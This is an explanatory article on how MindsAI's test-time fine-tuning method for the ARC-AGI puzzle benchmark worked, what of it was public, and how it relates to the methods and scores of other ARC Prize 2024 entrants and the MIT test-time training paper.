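# MindsAI's influence on test-time training research after ARC Prize 2024

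## What had MindsAI built, and how much of it was public?

MindsAI was a small research team that Jack Cole led with Mohamed Osman. Michael Hodel worked with them in 2024. The team worked on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples. MindsAI's program kept training its model during the test, whereas most language models answer test questions with fixed weights. For each puzzle, it made practice material from the puzzle's own examples and adjusted the model's weights on that material before answering. This is called test-time training, an idea older than MindsAI, and the team calls its own version test-time fine-tuning (TTFT).

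In 2024 MindsAI got the highest score in ARC Prize, a public contest on the ARC benchmark, and did not release its code. Other teams in the contest also trained at test time, and more did so later. How much MindsAI influenced them depends partly on what it had built and partly on what outsiders could have learned about its work.

### The puzzles, and two ways to solve them

The contest used the 2019 version of the benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from a harder successor. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Each puzzle starts with two or more demonstration pairs, usually about three, each made up of an input grid and its correct output grid. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce an output that matches the correct one exactly.

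Every puzzle has its own rule. *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) gives an example in which each red cell gains four yellow cells at its corners, each blue cell gains four orange cells at its sides, and cyan and magenta cells stay as they were. A person sees this almost at once, needing only what a small child knows about objects, shapes and counting.

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles. Chollet published 400 easy ones for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation. Another 100 are "semi-private". The organisers use them to test commercial models through the companies' interfaces, so they may have leaked. The last 100 are private and are used to test contest entries on a machine with no internet connection. Scores on different sets are not directly comparable, because the sets probably differ in difficulty and the published puzzles may have been in a model's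 training data. All the MindsAI scores below are on the private set.

A program can attack such a puzzle by induction, also called program synthesis, in which it searches for code that turns every demonstration input into its output, then runs that code on the test input. It can also use transduction, which means predicting the output grid directly without writing down a rule. Induction has a built-in check, since code that fails on the demonstration pairs can be discarded. Brute-force program search dominated the first contest on the benchmark, in 2020, and the winner scored 20% with it. MindsAI used transduction. Cole and Osman argue that writing a correct general program is harder than producing the output grid directly, and in their early trials code generation did worse.

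According to Chollet and colleagues, however, no system that used transduction with a frozen model scored above 11%. They presumably mean on the private set, because their leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private set, from a plain prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 5% there. In their view, frozen models scored poorly because they apply patterns from their training data, and the puzzles were designed to have no precedent in it. Scores rose sharply in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% on the semi-private set, according to an announcement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced.

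### How the method worked

Cole and Osman's paper is the fullest account of the method. They wrote it after the contest, and its experiments use a simpler system than the winning entry.

MindsAI started from LongT5, a language model with an encoder that processes the whole input text and a decoder that writes the answer. Each puzzle is entered as a single string, with a digit for each colour, rows laid end to end, and words such as "train", "input" and "output" marking the parts. The encoder can relate any cell to any other, including an input cell to the output grid that comes later in the string. GPT-style models process text from left to right, so they process each input cell without access to the output grid that follows it. Cole and Osman found that left-to-right models of similar size did substantially worse, but they could not establish whether the reading order or some other design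 difference was the cause.

It is unclear which model competed in 2024. Chollet and colleagues describe the entry as a "Salesforce T5 series model", but LongT5 came from Google. Either they mislabelled it or the entry used another member of the T5 family.

Before the test, Cole and Osman did a great deal of ordinary training on a mix of language datasets, programming datasets and synthetic puzzles from several generators. One kind of generator combines functions from a small puzzle-making language, and the model has to name the functions as well as draw the output grid. Training on both tasks worked better than training on either alone. Other generators produce cellular automata, patterns from equations, or damaged symmetrical pictures to repair. The team also used RE-ARC, Hodel's software for generating new examples of the 400 public training puzzles. When a synthetic puzzle might be ambiguous,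 they preferred to give too much information, because the model could otherwise store an arbitrary interpretation in its weights instead of working out the rule from the examples.

MindsAI's next step, training the model on the test puzzle itself, set it apart. The puzzle comes without its answer, but its demonstration pairs include theirs. The program can hide the output of one pair and train the model to predict it from the others. This creates a smaller puzzle with a known solution, called a leave-one-out task.

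Take a puzzle with three demonstration pairs, A, B and C. Hiding the outputs in turn gives 3 leave-one-out tasks: predict C from A and B, B from A and C, A from B and C. The two remaining pairs can stand in either order, which makes 6. Every grid in the task can then go through the same rotation or reflection, and a square has 8 of these (counting the one that changes nothing). So the program has

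3 × 2 × 8 = 48

practice puzzles before it touches the colours. Shuffling the ten colours multiplies the number again, by up to 10! = 3,628,800, though a puzzle with few colours yields far fewer distinct versions. In the example with the red and blue cells, a recoloured copy might have green cells gaining grey corners. These changes, known as augmentations, alter the look of the puzzle and leave the underlying relation between input and output intact. They cannot supply evidence that was never there, of course. With only two demonstration pairs, each practice task has a single example to go on, and one example often fits several rules.

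The program briefly fine-tunes the model on this material, producing a separate variant for each puzzle. It updates all the weights instead of using a less compute-intensive method such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones. Cole and Osman say they chose full updates for simplicity and reliability, but concede that lighter methods might work as well.

Cole and Osman explain why test-time training helps in terms of what they call framing. In one of their examples, the correct answer is the colour of the line that crosses no other line. A model might settle on "the thinnest line" because that happens to fit the demonstrations it has looked at, and then look for the wrong feature in every grid. If the thinnest line gives the wrong colour on a practice task, the error produces a weight update that pushes the model towards another interpretation. They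 also suggest a smaller benefit. A model that has the right rule may still get a cell or two wrong, and a little practice on that rule helps it apply the rule more accurately.

The tuned model then answers using a procedure the team named AIRV (augment, inference, reverse augmentation and vote). The program rotates or flips the test puzzle, has the model predict an output for each version, returns each prediction to the original orientation, and picks the most common grid. Voting works because correct predictions all produce the same grid, while wrong ones tend to differ. For each prediction, the program also uses beam search, which keeps several partial answers as the model writes, so that one early wrong cell doesn't ruin the grid.

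### What the steps were worth

Cole and Osman tested three sizes of LongT5 on the private set and got these percentages:

| Model | No test-time method | AIRV alone | TTFT with AIRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, about 10% of the training data | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Base, all the training data | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large, about 10% of the training data | 10 | 18 | 26 |

They describe the base model's gains as 260% from AIRV and a further 300% from TTFT, but those figures are multiples. AIRV multiplied the score by 2.6, from 5 to 13, and TTFT then tripled it to 39. As percentage increases, the gains are 160% and 200%, which are still large.

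The jump from 13 to 39 is the best evidence that retraining on each puzzle produced most of the improvement. Cole and Osman did not test TTFT without AIRV, so we don't know how much the voting still contributed once the model had been tuned. Some of the gain from 5 to 13 may also have come from beam search, which they mention only for the two configurations with AIRV.

Comparing the rows is harder. The large model beats the base model when neither has been tuned on the puzzle, but scores far lower once both have. Cole and Osman conclude that brief training at test time works well because of heavy training on ARC-like puzzles beforehand. If so, which is plausible, anyone copying only the test-time step would gain much less from it. But the base model differs from the other two in size as well as in training, and nobody ran a fully trained large model. A larger model also gets through fewer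 updates in the time available. Cole and Osman doubt that speed fully explains the result, since the base model also gained more than the small one (3 times against 2.4). With only 100 puzzles, chance alone can move a score like 39 by about five points.

All of this ran within two hours on a single P100, an old graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. That allowed an average of 72 seconds for each of the 100 puzzles, with training and answering combined.

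### The scores, and the decision not to publish

MindsAI's public record starts with the 2023 ARCathon, a contest run by Chollet and Lab42, a non-profit AI lab in Davos. Cole and Osman write that an early version of their approach took first place, but they don't say whether another team shared first place. Chollet and colleagues report that the team's score was 33% at the end of the contest.

ARC Prize 2024 ran from 11 June to 10 November and allowed each entry twelve hours on a P100, six times what the experiments in the table had. By 19 July, MindsAI had passed 40%, according to an ARC Prize newsletter. The team finished with 55.5%. Cole and Osman credit Hodel with a significant part in that year's success and note that adding RE-ARC to the training data improved results, but they do not break down the rise in score any further.

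Their paper gives a different final score, 58%, which they attribute to a version with "more optimizations and extended ARC training". That explains why the score is higher than the 39% in their table, but not why it is higher than the organisers' 55.5%. The organisers' figure covers the score "during the competition", so the extra points could come from a run after the deadline, but this is a guess because neither account mentions one. The 55.5% figure is the one to use for comparisons with other contestants.

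The rules required winners to open-source their solutions. MindsAI chose not to, so it could not win a prize, and the $25,000 for first place went to a team that scored 53.5%. ARC Prize (2024) gave no reason for MindsAI's choice. Its announcement cited the case as a sign that the prize's incentives did not quite suit well-funded start-ups, and promised a redesign for 2025.

### What an outsider could have known

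MindsAI did not release code for its system as a whole, but the team had talked about its method for over a year by the time the contest closed.

The earliest item is a 2023 post by Cole and Osman on Lab42's website, "Dataset-induced meta-learning (and other tricks)". "Dataset-induced meta-learning" refers to the training stage, where a sufficiently varied set of puzzles forces a model to learn how to learn from examples because memorising answers no longer works. Cole and Osman's 2025 paper cites the post as a basis for two academic groups' use of test-time fine-tuning, so by their account the test-time step was already published in 2023.

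Cole also gave Lab42 an interview about the method, and in June 2024 Cole, Osman and Hodel talked for more than two hours on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. The team explained on the podcast that it fine-tuned a language model on a large purpose-made dataset and then fine-tuned it again at test time, and Hodel talked about generating puzzles. Barbadillo (2024), a competitor who drew on both interviews, quotes the team in *Solution Summary* naming the main elements of its solution as training on synthetic and augmented data, test-time fine-tuning, and AIRV. He found "little information but enough to make educated guesses" and replicate the results.

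Chollet reached a much wider audience. On the day the contest opened, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, about Cole's 35% score with a model of only 240 million parameters. Chollet replied that the approach relied on training with millions of generated puzzles and on fine-tuning a version of the model for every test problem. Without the fine-tuning, he said, the score drops to 1 or 2%. That is lower than the 5% Cole and Osman later reported for their untuned base model, or the 13% with voting, though he may have had an earlier system in mind. He called the rest "a bunch of tricks on top". Listeners would have learned that retraining on each puzzle was worth trying, and roughly how much the score depended on it, but Chollet did not explain how to build training examples from a puzzle whose answer is missing,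 and he did not mention voting.

The public record was uneven. AIRV was easy to copy because its name describes the procedure. Part of the training data was also free to download, since Hodel had released RE-ARC in 2024. The name "test-time fine-tuning" is much less informative, because it doesn't specify what to train on, for how many steps, or at what learning rate. Barbadillo hid one demonstration pair at a time and trained on the rest, but he presents this as "my interpretation of the test-time fine-tuning", which suggests that the interviews had not explained this procedure explicitly. The procedure is also a fairly natural guess for anyone who knows that the demonstration pairs are the only labelled data in the puzzle.

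The team's trained weights and most of its synthetic puzzles stayed private throughout the contest. More of the engineering became public in March 2025, when Osman described the LongT5 implementation in *Test-Time Adaptation*, another *Machine Learning Street Talk* interview. The interview was accompanied by a link to a draft of the paper. The other teams had built their own versions long before then.

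## How did test-time training reach the winners of ARC Prize 2024?

The contest's organisers, Chollet and colleagues, write that MindsAI "pioneered test-time training for ARC-AGI, beginning in 2023" and "inspired many teams to invent their own" versions. Cole and Osman were already writing about their method in 2023, which supports the first claim. The second is harder to check, because ARC Prize counted 1,430 teams in the contest and the best evidence about any of them is what the team itself wrote. The organisers dealt with competitors directly, so they may know of influence that nobody wrote down. When they announced the winners, they thanked Cole, Osman, Hodel and another researcher, Simon Ouellette, for work that "brought new members of the community quickly up to speed".

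These were the top scores on the private set:

| Place | Team | Score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | MindsAI | 55.5% | Not eligible |
| 1 | The ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| 2 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| 3 | alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| 4 | William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| 5 | PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

The organisers also gave awards for papers. A group led from Cornell University won the $50,000 first prize, and an MIT group came second. The ARChitects and Barbadillo each got $2,500 as runners-up.

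### Barbadillo's extension of MindsAI's method

In *Solution Summary*, Barbadillo calls MindsAI's method the most relevant prior work and describes his own entry as "an extension of the MindsAI approach".

Barbadillo's extension, Omni-ARC, is based on the idea that a model learns more about a puzzle by doing several tasks with it. Besides predicting the output grid, the model could generate new input grids, write a program that solves the puzzle, carry out a program it is given, or judge whether a proposed answer is right. Most of these tasks didn't work in time for the contest. Barbadillo spent about three weeks rewriting 285 training puzzles as Python code, but the resulting model solved only 5% of the public evaluation puzzles by writing programs. Training a model to pick out correct answers gave good results on published puzzles but no gain in the contest. His final entry used two of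 the tasks, predicting outputs and generating inputs. In one experiment, adding the second task raised the score on the public evaluation set from 10.7% to 13.1%.

Barbadillo first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters, on 1,420 distinct puzzles from public collections. During the test, his program tuned a separate copy of the model for each of the 100 hidden puzzles, with about 300 updates per puzzle and one practice example per update. Because time was limited, he set a higher learning rate than in the earlier training. He used LoRA and found no significant benefit from updating all the weights, which supports Cole and Osman's suspicion that a lighter method might have worked as well for them. Each tuned copy then made 96 predictions on transformed versions of its puzzle, and the program chose the answer by vote, as in MindsAI's AIRV.

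Training on each puzzle raised the number of private puzzles that one of Barbadillo's models solved from 11 to 33. Cole and Osman later reported the same threefold gain for their base model, though Barbadillo had only their interviews to work from. His final score of 40% measures the method less cleanly, because he also ran the winning program-search entry from the 2020 contest on the machine's main processor while the graphics cards were busy, and took one of his two attempts at each puzzle from each system.

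### How the ARChitects' system worked

The ARChitects were Daniel Franzen and Jan Disselhoff, of Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz. They described their entry in *The LLM ARChitect* (2024), written with David Hartmann of Lambda, a cloud-computing company that lent them servers. The paper reports that their best model was Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, which reads from left to right and has eight billion parameters, 16 times as many as Barbadillo's. To fit it on the contest's graphics cards, they stored each weight in four bits and trained with LoRA. They also cut the model's vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens (the units in which it reads text) to 64, so that each cell of a grid took exactly one token and the software could no longer merge neighbouring digits into a single number.

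Before the contest run, the winners trained the model on transformed copies of public puzzles. About 80% of the examples for the entry that scored 53.5% came from RE-ARC, a puzzle generator that anyone could download, made by MindsAI member Hodel.

The ARChitects then trained on the hidden puzzles, but in a different way from MindsAI. They split the puzzles in half between two graphics cards. Each card trained a single model on its half, going through the puzzles four times, and then used that model to answer them. The training took about five hours and twenty minutes. Franzen and Disselhoff also tried training further on each puzzle separately, but dropped this step because it raised the score too slightly to justify the time. Chollet had publicly described MindsAI's method as making a new model for every puzzle, and the winning entry did not do this.

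Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) trained their later system separately for each puzzle when they tested it on the public evaluation set in *Product of Experts with LLMs*. For each puzzle, the program returns to the original model and adds LoRA weights of rank 32, down from 64 in the contest. It then trains for 64 passes over that puzzle, changing the colours, orientation and order of the demonstration pairs between passes. This takes 51 seconds on average on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

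The ARChitects did not need to build leave-one-out tasks one at a time, because a model that reads from left to right can learn from several predictions in a single pass. Given the pairs A, B and C in sequence, it can learn to predict B's output from A, and C's output from A and B. Shuffling the order allows each pair to come last and be predicted from all the others.

Their program searches through possible grids cell by cell. The model assigns a probability to each colour for the next cell, and the program multiplies the probabilities of the colours it has chosen. Once the product falls below a cutoff, the program abandons that grid and returns to an earlier choice. With a cutoff of 0.2, for example, it would abandon a grid whose first three cells have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, because their product is 0.18. The probabilities of all complete grids add up to 1, so at most five can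 reach 0.2. This keeps the list of candidates short, and the program can build it without holding many partial grids in memory. The program repeats the search on 8 to 16 transformed copies of the puzzle and merges the results.

The last step is choosing two candidates to submit. MindsAI's AIRV counts how often each grid turns up. The ARChitects' program transforms each candidate along with its puzzle, has the model calculate the candidate's probability in each version, and multiplies the results. If one candidate has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.02 in two versions and another has 0.3 in both, the first has the higher average (0.31 against 0.30), but the program picks the second because its product is higher (0.09 against 0.012). A wrong answer can get a high probability in one version, especially when the model has to fix the top rows before it reaches the bottom ones, but a low probability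 in another version pulls the product down. In the 2025 tests, choosing by the product solved 71.6% of the puzzles and choosing by the average solved 66.6%. Franzen and colleagues trace the mathematics to Geoffrey Hinton's work on "products of experts", from around 2000.

They also measured what each step added, on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. The smaller model in the table has three billion parameters:

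| Steps included | Llama-3.2-3B | NeMo-Minitron-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First training only | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| Test-time training added | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| 16 transformed copies added | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| Product scoring added | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Search added | 61.4% | 71.6% |

Test-time training added about 26 points to each model, more than any other step. The table also helps show how much the transformed copies still contribute once the model has trained on the puzzle, which Cole and Osman's experiments left open. In the ARChitects' system, the copies added another 12 points to one model and 18 to the other. MindsAI may have gained less from them at that stage, since its encoder could already relate any cell to any other.

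### Whom the ARChitects credit

None of the 20 references in Franzen and colleagues' 2024 paper is for test-time training. The paper doesn't name MindsAI either, even though they write that their score put them in second place, which only makes sense if MindsAI was first.

A year later, Franzen and colleagues did give credit. They wrote that Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training in 2020, that it was "first suggested for ARC by Cole (2024)", and that the MIT group later popularised it. Their reference for Cole is his interview with Lab42. This shows whom they regard as first, but not where they got the idea. They list the interview as accessed on 29 January 2025, more than two months after the contest closed, but that could just be the day they checked the link.

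The winners very likely heard of MindsAI's method during the contest, since MindsAI was ahead of them on the leaderboard and Chollet's podcast interview had made the central idea widely known. The method probably influenced them, but neither paper documents this. A good deal of what they built, including the pooled training, the search and the scoring, could not have come from MindsAI's public statements.

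### What test-time training added to BARC

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), who won the first-place paper award for *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, came to test-time training from a different question. They asked whether it is better to find a rule first or to predict the answer directly. They trained one model to write Python programs and another to produce the output grid directly, using the same architecture and synthetic puzzles for both. They had language models create the puzzles by writing variations on programs that solve known ones. The models and puzzles together are called BARC.

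Li and colleagues added test-time training to the model that draws grids. This raised the model's score on the public evaluation set from 29.1% to 39.25%, and reranking the candidate answers raised it to 43%. Test-time training improved the score by about a third, much less than the threefold gains that MindsAI and Barbadillo saw. This is slightly at odds with Cole and Osman's view that the test-time step works because of heavy training on puzzles beforehand, since Li and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of puzzles to train on. But their model started from a much higher score, and it's risky to compare results on the public and private evaluation sets, so the smaller gain is weak evidence against that view.

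Li and colleagues credit the method to the same 2020 paper by Sun and colleagues, which applied it to image recognition. They also cite a June 2024 podcast interview with MindsAI, so they knew of the team's work, and it may well have encouraged them to try the method on these puzzles.

The main finding was that the program-writing model and the grid-drawing model often solved different puzzles. The first solved 38% of the 400 puzzles and the second 43%, but a system combining them solved 56.75%, or 227 puzzles, 55 more than the better model alone. At most 24.25% of the puzzles can have been solved by both models (38 + 43 − 56.75). Programs did better on puzzles that needed exact calculation or several concepts at once, and direct prediction did better on those that depended on a looser visual impression. The combined system tries programs first and uses the predicted grid only if no program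 reproduces the demonstration pairs.

Chollet and colleagues write that researchers noticed this difference as soon as direct prediction began to work on the benchmark, in late 2023, and they credit Cole and Osman with pioneering direct prediction too. Li and colleagues studied the difference in detail.

Other entrants also used the group's puzzles, with mixed results. The ARChitects added 200,000 of them to the training data for a run that finished after the deadline and scored 56.5%, one point above MindsAI. Barbadillo tried the same group's puzzles and saw no significant improvement. He guessed that the machine-written puzzles contained too little that was new. His model was also much smaller, which might have limited how much it could learn from them.

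### Entries that did without test-time training

The entrant known as alijs took third place without drawing on MindsAI's work. This entry scored 40%, the same as Barbadillo's, using brute-force program search, the technique that had won in 2020. The technique still worked partly because it could solve many of the private puzzles. ARC Prize reports that 49% of these puzzles had been solved by at least one team in the 2020 contest, and that all those teams used some form of the same search. That left plenty of room to improve on the old programs.

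The strongest results without retraining came on a separate public leaderboard, which offered no prizes but let entrants use the internet and about a thousand times as much computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, scored 43% on the semi-private set without any fine-tuning. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he describes having OpenAI's model write around 8,000 programs for each puzzle and choosing among them by how well they reproduced the demonstration pairs. His result became public on the same day as MindsAI's longest interview, and the podcast covered both approaches in *New "50%" ARC result and current winners interviewed*.

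Jeremy Berman took the lead with 53.6% by making the search for programs less random. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), his system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python functions, tested them on the demonstration pairs, and gave the best ones back to the model to revise. It could try up to 500 functions per puzzle. The same model had scored 14% with a plain prompt. A joint entry by the MIT and Cornell groups, which did use test-time training, came second with 47.5%.

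Barbadillo concluded from the contest that language models need test-time fine-tuning to do new tasks. Berman's score is hard to reconcile with that, because his system never changed the model's weights. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman argues that a model can make up for its weakness on new problems by generating many candidates and using the results to decide where to spend more computing power. Both may be right for different kinds of model. Barbadillo had tried and failed to reproduce Greenblatt's approach with small open models, so retraining may have been the better choice for a small model on the contest's hardware, while a large commercial model could solve new tasks by writing and testing programs.

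### Two errors in the organisers' account

Two claims about these systems in the organisers' technical report don't hold up. One is that direct prediction with a frozen model scores at most 11%. Cole and Osman passed that with AIRV alone, scoring 13% and 18% on the private set. They published those figures after the organisers' report came out, but Li and colleagues also got 18% on the private set from their grid-drawing model without test-time training. The 11% figure may come from Barbadillo's model, which scored 11% before he retrained it on each puzzle. The organisers could perhaps defend the claim by excluding systems that vote, since Cole and Osman got no more than 10% without voting. Even 18% is far below the 53.5% and 55.5% of the two leading teams, so the case for retraining still holds.

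The other error, which matters more for understanding what won, is Chollet and colleagues' claim that all the top scores came from combining direct prediction with program search. They list the ARChitects, Barbadillo and Berman among their examples. The claim is true of Barbadillo, who added the 2020 program, but not of the ARChitects, whose model predicts and scores grids and never writes a program. RE-ARC uses programs to generate puzzles, but it did so before the contest run began. The claim also doesn't fit Berman's system, where the model writes programs and doesn't predict grids directly, according to the organisers' own description.

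They also put the best single entry of either kind at around 40% and conclude that only a combination can compete for the top score. For program search on the private set, that figure matches alijs's score. For direct prediction, it is at least 13.5 points too low, because the ARChitects reached 53.5% that way. Li and colleagues' results show that a combination can beat either approach alone, but the ARChitects won first prize in 2024 using test-time training without program search.

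## What did the MIT paper show, and how does it relate to MindsAI's work?

The ARChitects credited MindsAI with first suggesting test-time training for ARC, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with popularising it. The MIT paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024), came out in November, just as the contest ended. The first version had six authors, covered only ARC, and had "Abstract Reasoning" in its title instead of "Few-Shot Learning", which means learning a task from a few examples. The revision added two authors and a set of language tasks. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2025) published the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, the following July.

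The MIT group removed parts of the method one at a time and measured how much each removal hurt performance, which MindsAI had not done publicly. The MIT group called parts of its method novel, but Cole and Osman of MindsAI later called the paper a replication of their own work.

### How the MIT system worked

Akyürek and colleagues used Meta's open Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. They first trained all of a model's weights on synthetic puzzles. Some of these came from Hodel's generator, RE-ARC, and others from 6,426 new generators written by OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They also added rotated, recoloured and otherwise altered copies. The GPT-written puzzles didn't help. After test-time training, a model trained without them did better than one trained on everything. The best mix in these tests combined puzzles from RE-ARC with simple transformations.

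During the test, the program makes leave-one-out practice puzzles from each test puzzle's demonstration pairs, as MindsAI's program does, and adds augmented versions of them. It keeps at most 250 practice puzzles per test puzzle and trains a new set of LoRA weights, called an adapter, on them. It goes through the practice puzzles twice, two at a time, so it makes at most 250 updates.

Each update reduces a loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct grids lower probabilities. Suppose a practice puzzle has K demonstration pairs, with inputs x₁ to x_K and outputs y₁ to y_K, and a held-out pair with input x\* and output y\*. If θ stands for the adapter's weights, the loss is

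L(θ) = −log p(y\* | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x\*; θ) − Σ log p(y_k | x₁, y₁, …, x_k; θ)

where the sum runs from k = 2 to K. The term before the sum is for the held-out output. The sum is for the demonstration outputs, which the model predicts from the pairs that come before them. It starts at the second pair because nobody can infer a rule before seeing an example of it.

When pairs A and B are shown and C is held out, a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to B's output and 0.25 to C's has a loss of 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. The loss would be zero if it assigned both outputs a probability of 1.

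The program rotates or reflects the puzzle, tries two orders of the demonstration pairs in each orientation, and has the model predict a grid each time. After undoing the transformations, it votes in two stages. It first picks the three most common grids within each orientation. Each orientation has only two predictions, so the program fills the remaining places with composites made from the most common version of each row or column. It then pools the candidates from all orientations and submits the two that appear most often. According to Akyürek and colleagues, this worked better than a single vote and came close to picking the right grid every time the model had produced it.

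The recipe is close to the one that Cole and Osman describe, with these differences:

| | MindsAI | MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LongT5, whose encoder reads the whole puzzle at once | Llama, which reads from left to right |
| Weights updated at test time | All of them | A LoRA adapter for each puzzle |
| Augmentation | Rotation, reflection, recolouring, reordering | The same, plus shifted, enlarged and mirrored grids |
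| Writing each grid | Beam search | Most likely token at each step |
| Choosing the answer | One vote | Two-stage vote |

Neither group tested its choices against the other's. Cole and Osman found that left-to-right models performed worse at a similar size, but the MIT group's largest model was far bigger than any they compared. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that mixes the two groups' choices by combining an encoder-decoder model like MindsAI's with test-time training through LoRA.

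### Which parts mattered

To find out what each part contributed, Akyürek and colleagues used the smallest Llama model on 80 puzzles from the public evaluation set, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty:

| Setup | Puzzles solved | Share of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 | 6% |
| Full method | 29 | 36% |
| No loss on demonstration outputs | 26 | 33% |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 | 28% |
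| Single pairs in place of leave-one-out tasks | 18 | 23% |
| No augmentation | 13 | 16% |

The revised manuscript prints some of these counts as percentages, such as "5% → 29%". They must be counts, because the manuscript also describes a drop of 11 puzzles as 38%, and 11 is 38% of 29. The same mistake may explain why the text lists the eight-billion-parameter model at 36% before test-time training, about twice its score on the full public set. If 36 is a count taken after test-time training, it equals 45%, which is close to the model's later result on all 400 puzzles.

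Augmentation mattered most, because without it the model has only a few practice puzzles to train on and can memorise them. The format of the practice material also mattered. Training on single input-output pairs gives the model no practice at working out a rule by comparing examples, which the test requires.

The result for the shared adapter is harder to reconcile with other evidence. The MIT group suggests that training a single adapter on puzzles in the same format pulls it in conflicting directions. Yet the ARChitects won the contest with pooled training, and found that further training on each puzzle improved results too little to justify the time. Their model was eight times the size of the MIT group's, so it may have been better able to learn many rules at once. They also tested something slightly different, because they added per-puzzle training to pooled training instead of replacing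 one with the other.

Small differences in the table, such as 26 versus 29 puzzles, deserve little weight, partly because the MIT group had used the same 80 puzzles to choose its learning rate and number of passes. The baseline seems to have lacked the transformed copies and the vote. If so, retraining doesn't account for the whole rise from 5 to 29.

Model size mattered less after test-time training. The MIT group's one- and three-billion-parameter models ended up with the same score, although the larger one had started ahead. The largest model that Cole and Osman tested also lost its lead after retraining. They attributed part of that to its lighter preparation, but the MIT group prepared all its models the same way and still saw the gap close.

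### The scores on the full benchmark

Test-time training and voting together raised the largest Llama model's score on all 400 public evaluation puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%. (The text of the first version gives the starting score as 39.3%, but that is the score of BARC, the Cornell-led group's system.) Akyürek and colleagues then applied their method to BARC's grid-drawing model and got 53.0%. They describe this as a 35% improvement over the 39.3% from BARC's own test-time training. The improvement is 23% over the 43% that the BARC group reached by reranking its candidates.

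Adding BARC's program-writing model brought the score to 61.9% according to the abstract, or 62.8% according to the results table. Both are slightly above the human average of 60.2% on these puzzles. The MIT group found that the retrained grid-drawing model solved 73.5% of the puzzles that the program-writing model solved, up from 42.2% before retraining. The BARC group had argued that the two kinds of model suit different puzzles. Some of that difference evidently arose because the grid-drawing model still had a lot of room to improve.

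The joint MIT and Cornell ensemble did much worse on hidden puzzles. ARC Prize measured its score on the semi-private set at 47.5%, over 14 points below its public score. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data. They also acknowledge that the public puzzles may have been in Llama's original training data, and that using 80 of them to choose settings could have biased the results.

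MindsAI's scores had shown a similar gap between the public and private sets. Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that in June 2024 Buck Shlegeris announced Greenblatt's 51% on public puzzles as if it had beaten MindsAI's 34% on the private set. MindsAI was apparently getting 54% on the public set at the time, though that figure comes from an unsigned comment in the notes to the team's podcast interview, which VoiceRank reposted. If it is right, MindsAI's score fell by about 20 points between the sets, and its unpublished system had matched the MIT group's 53.0% five months earlier. Akyürek and colleagues claim only to beat other open-source neural methods, which excludes MindsAI.

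The ensemble's 61.9% is therefore a poor guide to its performance on new puzzles, and the comparison with people holds only for the public set. The rise from 18.3% to 47.1% is better evidence for the method, because both scores come from the same model on the same puzzles. But the method took a lot of computing. Training and answering took about twelve hours for 100 puzzles, or roughly seven minutes each, compared with 72 seconds in Cole and Osman's experiments. The twelve hours were on an A100, a data-centre graphics card much faster than the contest's P100.

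### Beyond coloured grids

In the revised paper, Akyürek and colleagues also tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, mostly in ordinary language. They gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved examples of each task. With the examples in its prompt, the model answered 50.5% of the questions correctly. When they also trained an adapter on leave-one-out versions of the examples, the score rose to 57.8%. Both scores are averages over five random choices of examples, with standard errors well under one point, so the gain is not random variation.

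This experiment used none of the special preparation for ARC. The model received no synthetic training beforehand, and the examples were text, so the program could not rotate or recolour them. Training on single question-and-answer pairs reached only 51.5%, barely better than the prompt alone, so the leave-one-out format was again important. Unlike on ARC, a shared adapter improved the score. The instructions clearly distinguish the tasks, and some tasks are closely related, such as ordering three objects and ordering five.

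The benefit varied widely between tasks. Twelve improved by at least two points, with some of the largest gains on closing brackets in the right order and putting adjectives in their natural order. Two tasks got worse by at least two points. The larger drop, from 85.7% to 80.4%, was on evaluating logical expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". Akyürek and colleagues suggest that this task needs step-by-step calculation, which extra practice at giving the answer directly doesn't teach. They didn't combine test-time training with written reasoning, so we can't tell from their results whether it would still help a model that works through a problem before answering.

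In MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning*, Akyürek calls the method "genuine learning" and says that released models can't gain new skills on their own. But the learning is temporary, because the program returns to the original weights for the next task. The article also mentions uses from medical diagnostics to supply chains, which go well beyond what the experiments tested.

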